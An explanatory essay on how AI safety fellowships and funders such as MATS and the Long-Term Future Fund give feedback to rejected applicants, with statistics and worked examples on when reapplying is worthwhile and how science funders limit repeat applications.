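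TripleByte, a company that tested software engineers for employers, gave feedback to everyone it interviewed. According to someone who worked on the system, interviewers ticked boxes for problems such as poor use of a debugger, and each tick added a prewritten paragraph to the candidate's feedback. This took about 30 extra seconds per candidate. At that speed, the Future Fund could have given feedback to its 1,600 applicants in about 13 hours, once someone had written the paragraphs.

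*4 ways to give feedback to job or grant applicants* lists telling people whether they got through to the next stage as the form of feedback that takes the least work. This only works if applicants know how many stages there are and how many people usually pass each one.

#### Lawsuits and arguments

Many employers worry that a rejected applicant will use feedback as evidence of discrimination. One recruiter in effective altruism cited an American employer that said it wanted someone "with more energy" and faced an age discrimination suit. In Fortune's *What to say to your job applicant rejects* (2013), the lawyer Joseph Harris advises managers who insist on giving feedback to keep to the essential functions of the job, although employment lawyers generally wouldn't recommend giving any. Another person interviewed for the article thought a lot of employers' silence was plain laziness.

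The legal risk of giving feedback may be smaller than employers think. A company that runs practice interviews for engineers searched legal databases and spoke to labour lawyers. It found no case in which constructive feedback to a rejected engineer led to a lawsuit, though many disputes end in private settlements that such a search would miss. A lawyer in effective altruism also thought honest and tactful feedback carried minimal risk. But many fellowships take applicants from dozens of countries with different laws, and a small charity may reasonably decide that it can't afford to find out how large the risk is in each one.

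Careful wording can reduce the danger. A commenter on an essay about AI safety applications recommended starting sentences with "You didn't demonstrate" and then naming the skill. This describes what the applicant did during selection without judging what they are like.

Applicants may argue with feedback even if they don't sue. Kaplan-Moss, who has hired software engineers, has found that many candidates react to feedback with some anger, and he gives it only to people who ask. This is a good rule for criticism, but it works less well for telling applicants that they came close, because a discouraged applicant may never ask.

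#### Sometimes there is no personal reason

*Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* (Linsefors, 2023) makes the best case for giving rejected applicants little feedback. Linsefors had often heard, and once believed, that feedback should be easy because anyone who makes a decision must know the reason for it. When she evaluated applicants for AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, she found that this was true only when there was a fixed standard and everyone who met it got in. In such a process, most of the effort goes into borderline cases, and evaluators have to keep working on a decision until they can explain it.

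When there are only a few places, evaluators skim for the best applications and read those closely. Most of the others are rejected because they didn't stand out, which depends on who else applied. The same application might have got in the year before, or with two fewer rivals. Sometimes an evaluator has a vague bad feeling that they would have to investigate before accepting the person, but they never do because there are plenty of equally good candidates. Linsefors thinks that feedback based on such a feeling has little value, because another evaluator probably wouldn't share it.

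OSV, a fellowship and grant programme outside AI safety, gives a similar explanation in *Why We Don't Offer Individual Feedback On Applications*. It gets a couple of thousand applications a year for 30 awards and considers many of them good.

For competitive rounds, Linsefors recommends general feedback about how stiff the competition was and what it took to get in. *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants (BC #16)* (gergo, 2026) includes a good example, a rejection email sent to people who had applied to be director of ENAIS, a European AI safety network. The email's first list describes the strongest candidates, who tended to have a record of building up the AI safety field and to have been to several effective altruism conferences. The second gives reasons why others didn't progress. Some had more impressive careers than the person hiring but no experience of this kind of work, and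 others wanted to work on AI ethics rather than catastrophic risks. Several candidates said they appreciated the email.

Applicants still have to work out which reason applies to them, and the email warns that the lists are only general trends. But a senior manager with no AI safety experience could probably recognise themselves in the lists. Even imperfect feedback is useful to applicants who would otherwise invent a reason, as long as it is more accurate than their own guess.

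Linsefors's argument is also less persuasive for near misses. Evaluators have read their applications closely, and often someone has argued for accepting them. If they were rejected only for lack of places, the programme can tell them so, and that is useful to know.

### What funders tell people they don't fund

Many people who want to do AI safety research apply for grants, either instead of a fellowship or after failing to get one. For years, a common choice was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million. In 2023 it received about 911 applications and funded 196. A manager there said that the fund had once offered feedback to applicants but got too many requests, so it limited the offer to applications a manager was keen to comment on.

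One of its part-time grantmakers argued that detailed feedback was rarely worth the time, even though he liked giving it. He thought a quick comment seldom improved someone's plans, and might change them too much because it came from a funder. Turning a weak proposal into an excellent one usually took several conversations, and he could spend those hours finding better projects. He also said that most proposals that got serious consideration failed because the applicant seemed wrong for the project, which is hard to explain in an email and hard for the applicant to fix.

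The reply in *Grantmakers should give more feedback* comes from the founder of a national effective altruism group in Romania, who had applied to a sister fund. He says the fund gave no feedback by default and a single sentence on request. He accepts that long feedback may take too many resources, but he doesn't think this justifies giving almost no feedback. He thinks silence looks disrespectful to people who spent days on a plan, especially when the movement keeps telling them to apply if in doubt.

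Two commenters on his post gave reasons why funders find this hard. One, who had read proposals, said most were closer to making no sense than to needing one more improvement. The other suspected that grantmakers avoid naming an obvious flaw because the applicant would fix it and expect to succeed, even though several other flaws remained. But a third thought it was paternalistic to protect people from a bad rating.

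The Long-Term Future Fund also tried giving feedback to everyone at once. *The grant decision boundary* lists lightly fictionalised proposals that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months, such as a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. The list was partly meant to show donors what more money would fund, but it also gave applicants a rough idea of the standard for funding. Nobody could be embarrassed by it or argue with it, but applicants have to judge for themselves how their own proposals compare.

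The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is closing. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were moving on to other work. People with applications under consideration will get an answer either way, and the managers may pass promising applications to other funders if the applicant has agreed.

Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and promises quick, reliable replies. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* also promises regular public reports, quarterly at first, with examples of what the fund supported and why, but it doesn't promise individual feedback. The reports should help people write better proposals, but applicants who narrowly missed out would learn more from seeing examples of rejected proposals as well as funded ones.

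### Does an explanation help?

People in hiring tend to cite *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009), which combined 26 samples with 3,481 people in all. Explanations made applicants see the process as fairer and think better of the organisation. They also raised applicants' motivation to do well on tests and their scores on cognitive ability tests. The effect on perceived fairness was larger in real settings than in laboratories.

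This is limited evidence for feedback, because most of the explanations told people why they had to take a test and how it related to the job, rather than why they had failed, according to ScienceForWork's *Improving candidate experience for less than $1*, a summary for recruiters. The better test scores came from people who were more motivated *during* the test, so they don't show that rejected applicants would do better next time. The study supports explaining the process well, including on the day of the decision. ScienceForWork reports that explanations had more effect on fairness when they came after a personality test than before it.

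*Using Pre-Test Explanations to Improve Test-Taker Reactions* (McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) describes later experiments that also looked at explanations given before a test. In one experiment, with 269 working adults, the explanations made the process seem more open, respectful and reassuring.

Two older studies are slightly more relevant to rejection letters. *Explanations for selection decisions* (Ployhart, Ryan and Bennett, 1999) varied the explanation for the decision itself, and its first study measured what students thought of the process, the organisation and themselves. But the students were reading imaginary scenarios, and it is easier to stay calm about rejection when you never wanted the job. *To justify or excuse?* (2003) combined 54 samples from research on explanations in general. It found that explanations strongly affected whether people felt fairly treated and whether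 they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. A decent explanation could therefore plausibly keep some applicants from turning away from a programme, though most AI safety applicants have no working relationship with the programme to withdraw from.

Some rejection letters also seem to have changed careers. After the Centre for Effective Altruism turned her down for a job, Carly Tryens later wrote to thank the hiring manager for his insightful and encouraging reply. It arrived the day before a conference in Boston, and she thought a short, generic letter might have kept her at home. She went, which started a chain of events that led to a new job. She may well be right about the letter's effect, but stories like hers are a skewed sample, because people whom a letter didn't help have no reason to write and say thank you.

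### When feedback leads people to stop

The best evidence on how people act after bad news comes from start-up competitions. Howell (2021), in *Learning from Feedback*, studied founders who lost such competitions. Judges ranked the ventures in every competition, but only some competitions (34 out of 87, according to a 2018 draft of the paper) privately told founders their rank.

Founders with a low rank are more likely to give up anyway, because their ventures are weaker. Howell therefore compared two gaps:

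effect of bad news = (low-ranked − high-ranked, founders told) − (low-ranked − high-ranked, founders not told)

Each term is the share of losing founders who later abandoned their ventures. In an invented example, 46% of low-ranked losing founders and 42% of high-ranked ones quit when they aren't told their rank, a gap of four points. When they are told, 52% and 42% quit, a gap of ten points. Learning of their low rank has then led an extra six in every hundred low-ranked founders to quit, 13% more than the 46% who quit without being told.

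Howell's estimate was also 13%. The size is uncertain, because Howell's 2017 draft, which used 96 competitions, put it at about 26%. Comparing the gaps also can't show by itself which group changed. If the figures for founders who knew their rank had been 49% and 39%, the gap would still be ten points, but half the change would come from high-ranked losers being encouraged. Howell also matched ventures with similar ones, and attributes the result to negative feedback. Still, near misses who learn that they are near misses may become more likely to continue, which is what a programme would want.

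Giving up isn't always a bad result either. A founder who drops a hopeless company can start another or take a job, and an applicant who stops after five clear rejections may find work they are much better at. But some people who ignore discouragement turn out to be right. Howell mentions Jeff Bezos, whom many investors reportedly turned down when he was starting Amazon.

Founders in Howell's study reacted more strongly when the feedback was more precise, which suggests that they treated it as information and not simply as an insult. The effect was also twice as large among women. This fits the finding that rejection put female executives off an employer more than it did men, though the women in Howell's study were responding to a rank and not only to losing. The result doesn't show whether women overreacted or men paid too little attention. Either way, an AI safety programme that starts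 sending blunt scores could end up with fewer women among its returning applicants, so it ought to check whether this happens.

A large programme could test how its rejection letters affect whether people apply again. It could randomly choose half of its rejected applicants to get a more informative letter, send the rest the usual one, and then track who applied again anywhere in the field. If 20% of people normally do, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. Measuring whether the right people had applied again would take longer.

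### Kindness, improvement and the truth

People who write rejection letters usually want to be kind, and may also want to help the applicant improve or tell them honestly how close they came. A letter to a near miss can do all of this, because the truth is encouraging. When an applicant is far below the standard, softening the assessment to spare their feelings may mislead them. Advice on how to improve can also mislead them if it implies that one more course would be enough.

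The most common compromise is to praise everyone. The MATS fellow who wrote *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* had several rejections before getting in, and found it hollow to read that programmes had been impressed. An invented letter shows the problem:

> Thank you for applying. Your background impressed us, and it was painful to turn away so many excellent people. We very much hope you'll try again.

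Suppose a programme rejects 100 people, of whom ten are near misses, and sends this to all of them. A reader who wants to know whether they came close can work out the odds:

chance of being a near miss = near misses who got the letter ÷ everyone who got the letter

That is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, the same as before they opened it. The weaker applicants may feel a little better, but the near misses have lost something, because no warm words are left that would mean anything to them. Here is a letter that only the near misses get:

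> You were one of the ten strongest people we turned down. Two mentors wanted to work with you, but each had only one place. Your experiment was well designed, but you didn't explain what you would have done if it had failed.

Even if the programme mistakenly sends this to five people who weren't close, the reader's chance of being a near miss is 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The last sentence also gives the reader something to work on.

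The programme can send the other 90 people general advice, the number of applicants and the usual reasons for rejection, without being harsh or adding praise. But if applicants know that a special letter exists, those who don't get one can infer that they weren't among the strongest rejections. One applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risks, recalled being told explicitly that their proposal wasn't in the top few per cent of rejections and that they would therefore get no detailed feedback. The fund had already ranked the applications, so the message took no extra work. The applicant dropped the project in that form, and still thought afterwards that this had been the right decision.

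MATS could send a similar message with almost no extra work by telling applicants how they were graded on its test of research judgment. About 394 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort took the test, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. Each was graded with one of a few labels, including "Exceeds", "Meets", "Near" and "Below" expectations, according to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* in the selection analysis.

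Applicants should weigh such a signal by how reliable it is, and programmes can be honest about that as well. MATS's overall application score only weakly predicted which applicants its mentors would want, so a low score from the first few minutes of screening is not a good reason to leave the field. A mentor who has read someone's work test and interviewed them knows much more, though mainly about how well the person would suit one project.

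## When should a rejected applicant apply again?

A rejected applicant should usually apply again if the first stage takes only an hour or two, especially if they got far last time or have done new work since. In MATS's summer 2026 round, nearly half of the applicants that streams ranked had applied before. That doesn't prove that reapplying makes anyone a stronger applicant. Someone with many rejections in a row probably needs to change something before trying again.

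### How returning applicants did at MATS

About 26% of MATS 10.0 applicants had applied to an earlier cohort. The figures below, from MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, show how many of them the streams ranked.

| Ranked applicants | Returning | First-time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks, out of everyone who applied | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) | 2.4 |
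| Empirical track, out of those who reached the streams | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) | 1.8 |

MATS concludes that returning applicants did better mostly because they passed the earlier stages more often, and that the streams treated the two groups similarly. The table doesn't support this. The ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.8, which is still a large difference, and the gap grows from 9 to 11 percentage points.

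For the empirical track, the advantage splits into two parts:

overall advantage = (advantage in reaching the streams) × (advantage once there)

Returning applicants reached the streams in the empirical track 1.56 times as often as first-timers (49% compared with 31%). Among applicants who got that far, streams ranked returning applicants 1.77 times as often. Overall, returning applicants were ranked about 2.8 times as often, and the later stage contributed slightly more to this advantage.

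Both figures are rough. The 1.56 counts everyone who applied, including people who never chose the empirical track, so it would be too low if returning applicants chose that track less often. The number of people who reached the streams is also uncertain. The comparison uses 791 people who had chosen the empirical track and later listed at least one stream of any kind, but the stage-by-stage count from MATS has only 638. If about 71% of the extra 153 people were first-timers, instead of the 65% in the group as a whole, the two stages would contribute equally. The safest conclusion is that each stage accounts for about half.

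The scores don't explain why streams preferred returning applicants. Among people who reached the streams, returning applicants averaged 2.51 on the 0-to-4 composite and first-timers 2.44. Mentors apparently saw something the composite didn't capture, such as a better research proposal or a more sensible choice of streams.

### Did applying again make them better?

We can't tell that from these results, because stronger applicants may have been more likely to apply again. The same selection problem (collider bias) makes the studies of scientists hard to interpret.

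Selection alone could explain why returning applicants do better than first-time applicants. Suppose MATS has rejected 1,000 people, none of whom has improved since. In this invented example, streams would rank 30% of the strongest 100 and 3.5% of the other 900 if they applied again. If everyone came back, streams would rank about 6% of them, close to the real figure for first-time applicants. If only 60 of the strongest 100 and 75 of the others came back, streams would rank about 15%, which is the real figure for returning applicants.

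For selection alone to produce such a gap, strong applicants would have to reapply about seven times as often as the rest. That is a large difference, so some of the real gap may well come from applicants improving or knowing how the form works. But near misses have more reason to reapply, and discouragement probably keeps many weaker applicants away, so selection could still explain much of it.

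MATS can't separate these explanations because it asked applicants only whether they had applied before, not which cohort they had applied to or how far they had got. The returning applicants may include a few who had turned down an earlier offer.

An applicant therefore shouldn't treat 15.2% as their own chance. It is an average over people who chose to apply again, many of them probably for a good reason. Someone MATS rejected in the first stage who sends the same application a few months later should expect a lower chance.

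### What a run of rejections means

Suppose an applicant doesn't know whether they are competitive yet, and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. A competitive applicant has a 20% chance with each application, and one who isn't competitive yet has a 2% chance. If each decision is independent, the chance that they are competitive after *n* rejections is:

0.8ⁿ ÷ (0.8ⁿ + 0.98ⁿ)

| Rejections so far | Chance of being competitive | Chance that the next application succeeds |
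|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% |

Five rejections are therefore weak evidence, and ten are fairly strong evidence, although even ten don't settle the matter.

The 20% and 2% are invented, but they are close to some real figures. In the results from MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, streams ranked about 19% of the empirical applicants whose composite scores were in the top two fifths, and about 2% of everyone else. (An offer is harder to get, since only two thirds of ranked applicants received one.)

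#### Ten rejections of the same application

The calculation is wrong if the applications share a weakness. Most people send every programme nearly the same CV, references and description of their work. If the CV leaves out an applicant's best project, ten programmes may all reject them for that reason, and the tenth rejection adds almost no new information.

Suppose half of all competitive applicants have an application that hides their ability, so these applicants also have only a 2% chance each time. After five rejections, the chance that an applicant is competitive is then 41% instead of 27%, and after ten it is 36% instead of 12%. An unchanged application has only about a 3% chance of succeeding on the next attempt, so the applicant has less reason to resend it, despite having more reason to believe in their own ability.

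Strong candidates are sometimes rejected because of weak applications. In *The Application is not the Applicant*, a recruiter describes offering a conversation to everyone who wasn't given an interview. Some of them would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. Other people looked worse in interviews than on paper, but the recruiter had found underwhelming applications far more common than exaggerated ones. Reviewers can accept missing some good people when they have plenty of others, so a rejection is less reliable evidence about the person than an acceptance.

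The post recommends rereading a rejected application to see what the reviewer saw, and reading guides for reviewers to learn how to write applications. Both take only an hour or two, so they are a good first step after several early rejections.

#### How far the applicant got

A rejection after an interview means something quite different from a rejection at the first screen. Suppose that half of competitive applicants reach a work test or interview, compared with a tenth of those who aren't competitive yet, and that the chances of an offer are still 20% and 2%. A late rejection then happens to 30% of competitive applicants and 8% of the others:

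chance of being competitive after one late rejection = 30 ÷ (30 + 8) = 79%

An applicant who started at 50% confidence should drop to 36% after one early rejection, but should be more than 50% confident after a rejection in the final round.

These rates are also similar to MATS's. Streams invited about 46% of the empirical applicants in the top two fifths by score to a work test or interview, or ranked them without one, compared with 10% of the rest. This gap is partly due to MATS using the score to decide who reached the streams, but mentors did mostly engage with people who looked strong on paper.

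Applicants who only just got through to the streams also had a real chance of a place. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that streams ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth of the applicants who reached them, 7% of the next tenth, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, although the commentary beside it claims that streams almost never ranked people from the bottom tenths. Such large jumps between groups of about 60 people suggest that something besides the score affected the rankings. MATS advanced some applicants as special cases, which may be part of the reason.

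#### One acceptance and ten rejections

One person who got into MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, 11.0, had already been rejected by Astra and an OpenAI safety fellowship. They applied to nine MATS streams. Eight rejected them, and the ninth, led by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them.

The simple calculation would give this person a 12% chance of being competitive after ten rejections. But the eight streams all saw the same background and test results, so their decisions weren't independent. Luck also matters a good deal when the chances are this low. Someone with a 20% chance each time would get at most one acceptance from 11 applications about a third of the time, and none about one time in 12.

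The applicant had three research papers in other areas but no machine learning experience on their CV. They thought they had done badly on the coding test. They got the impression that their essay was the main reason they got an interview, because it described which models they would run, how early results would change their plans and how they would evaluate the outcome.

This is one account by someone who got in, so we can't infer from it how many people with ten rejections never get in. But it shows why an applicant shouldn't count each stream's rejection as a separate failure.

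### What one more application costs

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested treating the decision as a bet. Applying is worthwhile if:

chance of an offer × value of the offer > expected hours × value of an hour

The commenter's example has a 1% chance of an offer worth $20,000, so the expected benefit is $200. The first stage takes one hour and the whole process takes 40, with time worth $20 an hour. The commenter puts the maximum cost at $400, but 40 hours at $20 an hour is $800, so completing every stage would cost four times the expected benefit.

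But hardly anyone with a 1% chance completes every stage. Suppose everyone does the one-hour first stage, one in five goes on to a stage that takes nine hours, and one in 20 does a final stage that takes 30:

expected hours = 1 + (0.2 × 9) + (0.05 × 30) = 4.3

At $20 an hour, this costs $86, less than half the expected benefit. An applicant can also stop after any stage if their chances still look poor.

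The same analysis works for MATS. The fellow in the autumn cohort spent 35 to 40 hours on the process, 20 to 25 of them writing 4,500 words for the nine streams. They thought 24 hours would be enough for most people like them. Combining that estimate with the share of summer applicants who reached each stage gives a rough figure for the expected time spent on an application.

| Stage | Hours | Share who get there | Expected hours |
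|---|---|---|---|
| First application | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Tests | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Applications to streams | 12 | 36% | 4.4 |
| Interview preparation | 6 | 24% | 1.4 |
| Total | 24 | | 11.4 |

At $20 an hour, spending 11.4 hours on an application costs $228, so applying for an offer worth $20,000 would be worthwhile with just over a 1% chance of getting it. At $50 an hour, the chance has to be nearly 3%. The average summer applicant had a 5.7% chance of an offer, so most people would be right to try.

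Returning applicants may need even less time. For its January 2027 cohort, MATS lets people who applied in earlier 2026 rounds sign in and pre-fill the form. Empirical applicants also don't have to write anything for the streams until they pass the standard tests.

The $20,000 is the most doubtful number. It should measure how much better the offer is than whatever the applicant would otherwise do, so it could be near zero for someone who already has a good place elsewhere, or much higher for someone who thinks the fellowship would change their whole career. The calculation also leaves out lost morale, which after ten rejections may matter more than the hours.

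The applicant's chance of an offer is also uncertain, but the commenter suggests estimating it from past applications. Someone who has reached the final round in two out of ten applications, each time with about five finalists, has a chance of roughly 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This is better than estimating from their zero offers, which would make every future application look worthless.

### Do repeated attempts lead to success?

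Repeated attempts pay off for some people, but persistence alone doesn't seem to be enough. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared people who eventually succeeded after repeated failures with people who stopped without succeeding, using 776,721 R01 grant applications and records of start-up founders and terrorist organisations. Two of the three researchers behind the NIH near-miss study also worked on this paper.

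Scientists' scores improved between their first failure and the last attempt before their losing streak ended, which would not be expected if success were only a matter of luck. But many people never succeeded. In the sample that the study used to compare timing, 43,705 NIH applicants eventually won a grant and 15,132 gave up without one. Among start-up founders, 2,455 succeeded and 16,656 failed.

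The people who succeeded hadn't made more attempts than those who never did. Among NIH applicants with at least five failures in a row, those who eventually succeeded hadn't started with better scores, but their scores had improved by the second attempt, while the others' had not. This difference was barely statistically significant (p-values between 0.04 and 0.05), and only about 145 people in the comparison never succeeded, so it is suggestive evidence at best.

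Eventual winners also came back sooner each time. Yin and colleagues found that the gap between failures followed roughly this pattern:

gap after the nth failure = gap after the first × n^(−γ)

Among NIH applicants who eventually succeeded, the gaps between applications got shorter, and γ, which measures how quickly they shortened, was about 0.35. If the first gap was 12 months, the second would be about nine months and the fourth about seven. People who never succeeded showed no such shortening. The timing of the first three failures alone predicted the eventual outcome moderately well.

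To explain this, the researchers built a model in which an application has many parts, such as the budget, the methods and the early data. For each new attempt, the applicant either writes a new version of each part or reuses the best one from their last few attempts. The better a part is, the more likely they are to reuse it, which saves time. In one simulation, applicants who drew on only their last attempt soon stopped improving, while those who drew on their last two kept getting better.

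A fellowship applicant could take this as a reason to keep an essay that won an interview and rewrite the others, instead of starting from scratch. But the successful group was the only one in which the researchers could check how people reused parts, so the data don't show that starting from scratch held the others back.

The results don't show that applying sooner causes success, either. A scientist whose project is going well has more to put in the next proposal and will naturally submit it earlier. The study also counted people as unsuccessful if they hadn't applied for at least five years after their last failure, which includes people who had found other work. NIH applicants get written comments from reviewers, whereas many rejected fellowship applicants have to guess what went wrong.

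### What to change before the next attempt

#### Finish some research

One applicant to MATS 6.0, the summer 2024 cohort, had been unsuccessful in earlier rounds and had wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped. This time 12 mentors offered interviews and five offered places, which was unusually many. The applicant concluded that the earlier applications had probably lacked exciting AI safety research. Mentors were most interested in two projects, one on making models forget dangerous knowledge and one on testing how well AI systems act on their own, and asked little about the applicant's software engineering.

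This applicant thought the written answers had mattered less than expected, and got interviews from only three of the 13 mentors they wrote answers for. One mentor made an offer without any written answers. The fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort thought the essay had been decisive. Both may be right, because an applicant with no directly relevant projects to point to has to use the essay to show how they think.

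Taking more courses seems to help much less. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed barely predicted whether streams ranked them. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher count only about 52% of the time. This suggests that adding another activity to the list isn't enough, though experience may still matter, because the count treats a serious research project the same as a short course.

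How applicants ordered different risks from AI was a better predictor. Streams ranked 15.1% of the applicants whose order was closest to MATS's reference list, and 3.8% of those whose order was furthest from it. Reading more about the field might help someone do better on this question, but high scorers may also have been stronger in other ways.

MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that applicants with references from people at AI safety organisations were more likely to be ranked, by what appears to be 12.4 percentage points. A finished project under a mentor can produce a result and a reference, so it is a better use of six months than several introductory courses. The same summary reports that applicants did slightly worse if software flagged more of their text as AI-written.

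No single improvement is guaranteed to matter. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at three earlier cohorts and found nothing in the applications that strongly predicted mentors' later ratings in all three. Each comparison covered only 55 to 67 fellows, all of whom had already got in, so it could easily have missed a useful predictor.

#### Choose different streams

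In the overall analysis, MATS found that streams working on interpretability (how models work inside) gave more weight to mathematics and research skills. Those working on control and oversight (how to supervise systems that might misbehave) gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. A good engineer rejected by three interpretability streams may therefore do better applying to a control stream than to a fourth interpretability stream.

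The evidence on how many streams to choose is less clear. People who applied to more streams did better, but mostly because they were stronger applicants. Once MATS took their scores into account, applying to more streams helped only a little. The autumn fellow regretted applying to nine and recommended three to five, preferably streams with several mentors who would all read the same answers.

The data give one reason not to cut the preference list too far. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* covers 108 people who accepted places, of whom 90 ended up in a stream on their preference list. Of those 90, 66 got one of their top three choices and 24 went to a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. Some of those 24 might have missed out altogether if they had listed only three streams.

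#### Try a programme at another level

The person who compared rejection letters from 26 organisations also published a grid of programmes, arranged by subject and by how much preparation each one expects. A shortened version looks like this:

| Level | Technical research | Policy and governance | General and communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced, usually full-time | MATS, Astra, Anthropic Fellows | Horizon (placements in Washington) | Incubators for new organisations |
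| First mentored project | SPAR, ARENA, ERA | GovAI's fellowship | Tarbell (journalism) |
| Introduction | BlueDot, ML4Good | BlueDot's governance course | Lateral Workshop |
| Open to anyone | Hackathons, self-study | Replying to a government consultation | Writing in public |

The grid is useful because moving down a row solves a different problem from moving across a column. A policy specialist who keeps being rejected from technical fellowships may already be ready for an advanced policy programme, in which case an introductory machine learning course would delay them unnecessarily.

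Its author filled it in with Claude's help and says the placements are partly guesswork. One commenter objected to putting SPAR and AI Safety Camp, which are part-time and unpaid, in the same box as ERA, which they considered much more competitive. They preferred to separate part-time unpaid programmes, competitive paid fellowships and a small elite group.

A rejection from the top row doesn't always mean that someone should move down. The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS's winter 2026 round didn't get in but got an offer from Astra. The autumn fellow was rejected by Astra and got a place at MATS. For people close to the standard, applying to another programme in the same row may be just as sensible as applying to an easier one, and they can do both.

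#### Build skills outside the field

An applicant who is rejected at the first stage every time may learn more from a job elsewhere than from applying again. The September 2025 forum post that recommends this gives two examples from effective altruism. One person couldn't find a communications job in the movement, worked in other sectors for three or four years while volunteering and writing a blog, and now leads communications at a charity. The other had a PhD in evolutionary psychology, retrained in data science, spent three years as an AI consultant and then met a future employer at a conference.

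Neither went into AI safety, and the post features them because things had worked out for them. But both had kept in touch with the movement while working outside it, which is probably the easiest part of their example to copy. Someone who takes a software job and stops talking to people in AI safety may gain the right skills but not hear about the right opening.

### Is there time to prepare?

Applicants who expect AI to match people at most kinds of work within a few years may think that five years of preparation is too long and that they should keep applying now, even if their chance of acceptance is low.

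To show how uncertain such dates are, the September 2025 post quotes Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, who thought there was roughly a 50% chance that AI would have transformative effects by about 2030. He said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day. The post argues that if there is a good chance of more time, preparing for that future is a good bet, even though it may not succeed, as with most attempts to do good. Five years of work is also only about 10,000 of the 80,000 hours in a career.

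Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much the preparation helps. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance of getting in each year without more training, or a 40% chance after five years of it. Applying every year without it gives them about a 23% chance within five years. The table shows their chance of getting in while it still matters.

| Chance that five years is too long | Apply every year | Prepare for five years, then apply |
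|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 28% |
| 50% | 23% | 20% |
| 80% | 23% | 8% |

With these invented numbers, preparing is better if the chance of running out of time is below about 43%. The example slightly favours yearly applications because it treats each attempt as independent. But it also leaves out the extra years a person has to contribute if they get in early.

One of the post's commenters gave a different answer, reasoning that they wouldn't be in a position to help if powerful AI arrived tomorrow, so it made sense to prepare for the futures in which there was still something to do. This argument is convincing for a first-year student, but less so for an experienced engineer who could start useful work next month.

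Most applicants can apply while they prepare. MATS runs more than one round a year, and its first stage takes about two hours. People can also do a three-month SPAR project alongside a job. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly has more reason to choose a SPAR project than a two-year master's degree.

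## How can programmes keep capable applicants they turn away?

Most AI safety programmes do little for near misses beyond inviting them to apply again. Science funders have tried other approaches, including paying near misses for a year while they revise their applications and barring weak applicants from the next round. AI safety programmes could copy some of these cheaply. But nobody has shown that any of them keeps people in a field, and unless the number of places grows, keeping more applicants mostly means more people competing for the same places.

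### Who should hear "apply again"?

An open invitation to reapply gives unlucky applicants another chance. Of the two invented applicants in the previous section, one has a 20% chance of an offer each time and the other has a 2% chance. After three attempts, the stronger applicant has a 49% chance of at least one offer and the weaker one has a 6% chance. The two extra rounds therefore add 29 percentage points for the stronger applicant and four for the weaker one, for about the same amount of work.

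Inviting people to reapply doesn't create more places, though. If all 2,077 people who got no offer in MATS's summer 2026 round applied again and spent about 11 hours each, they would spend nearly 23,000 hours competing for roughly the same number of offers. Some would also put off other plans because a form letter encouraged them to reapply.

Science funders worry most about reviewers' time. The European Research Council has 91 review panels, which coped well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now get more than 250. In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, Leptin (2026) said that asking scientists to think harder about whether they were ready to apply had little effect, and announced that unsuccessful applicants would have to wait a year longer before reapplying.

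More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against the plan, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. They argued that the plan would penalise good proposals, discourage early-career researchers and do the most harm at poorer institutions. The ERC withdrew most of it within two weeks.

For the 2027 calls, the ERC (2026) kept its rules on reapplying for its three main grants. Applicants who score a C at the first step must miss two annual calls, and those who score a B must miss one. Applicants who reach the second step can reapply immediately, so near misses don't have to wait. The ERC tightened the limits only for Synergy Grants, which go to small groups, and it hasn't yet set the rules for 2028.

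Applications for the 2027 Starting Grants then rose by 60% to 7,710, so only about one in 20 would succeed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. We can learn little about waiting periods from this rise, because the ERC had left them unchanged and opened the grants to people at more career stages.

#### Britain's limit on repeated failure

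In 2009 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) planned a stricter approach. Applicants with a run of poor results would be barred from applying for 12 months, which would have excluded up to 250 researchers, about a tenth of applicants. Over 1,900 people signed a petition against the plan, according to Physics World's *UK research council backtracks on funding ban*. They were especially angry that it would count proposals submitted before the rule existed.

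EPSRC settled on a milder version, which began in April 2010. Scientists could make only one application in the next 12 months if both of these were true of their previous two years:

- At least three of their proposals had ranked in the bottom half or failed before reaching a panel.
- Fewer than 25% of their proposals had won funding.

EPSRC's *Unsuccessful applicants and resubmissions* reports that proposals fell by 35% "following the introduction of the policy", from 5,052 in 2008–09 to 3,263 in 2009–10. But if these are financial years, which end in March, the whole fall came before the limit took effect. The announcement may have put people off, or the fall may have come from EPSRC's other new rule against uninvited resubmissions.

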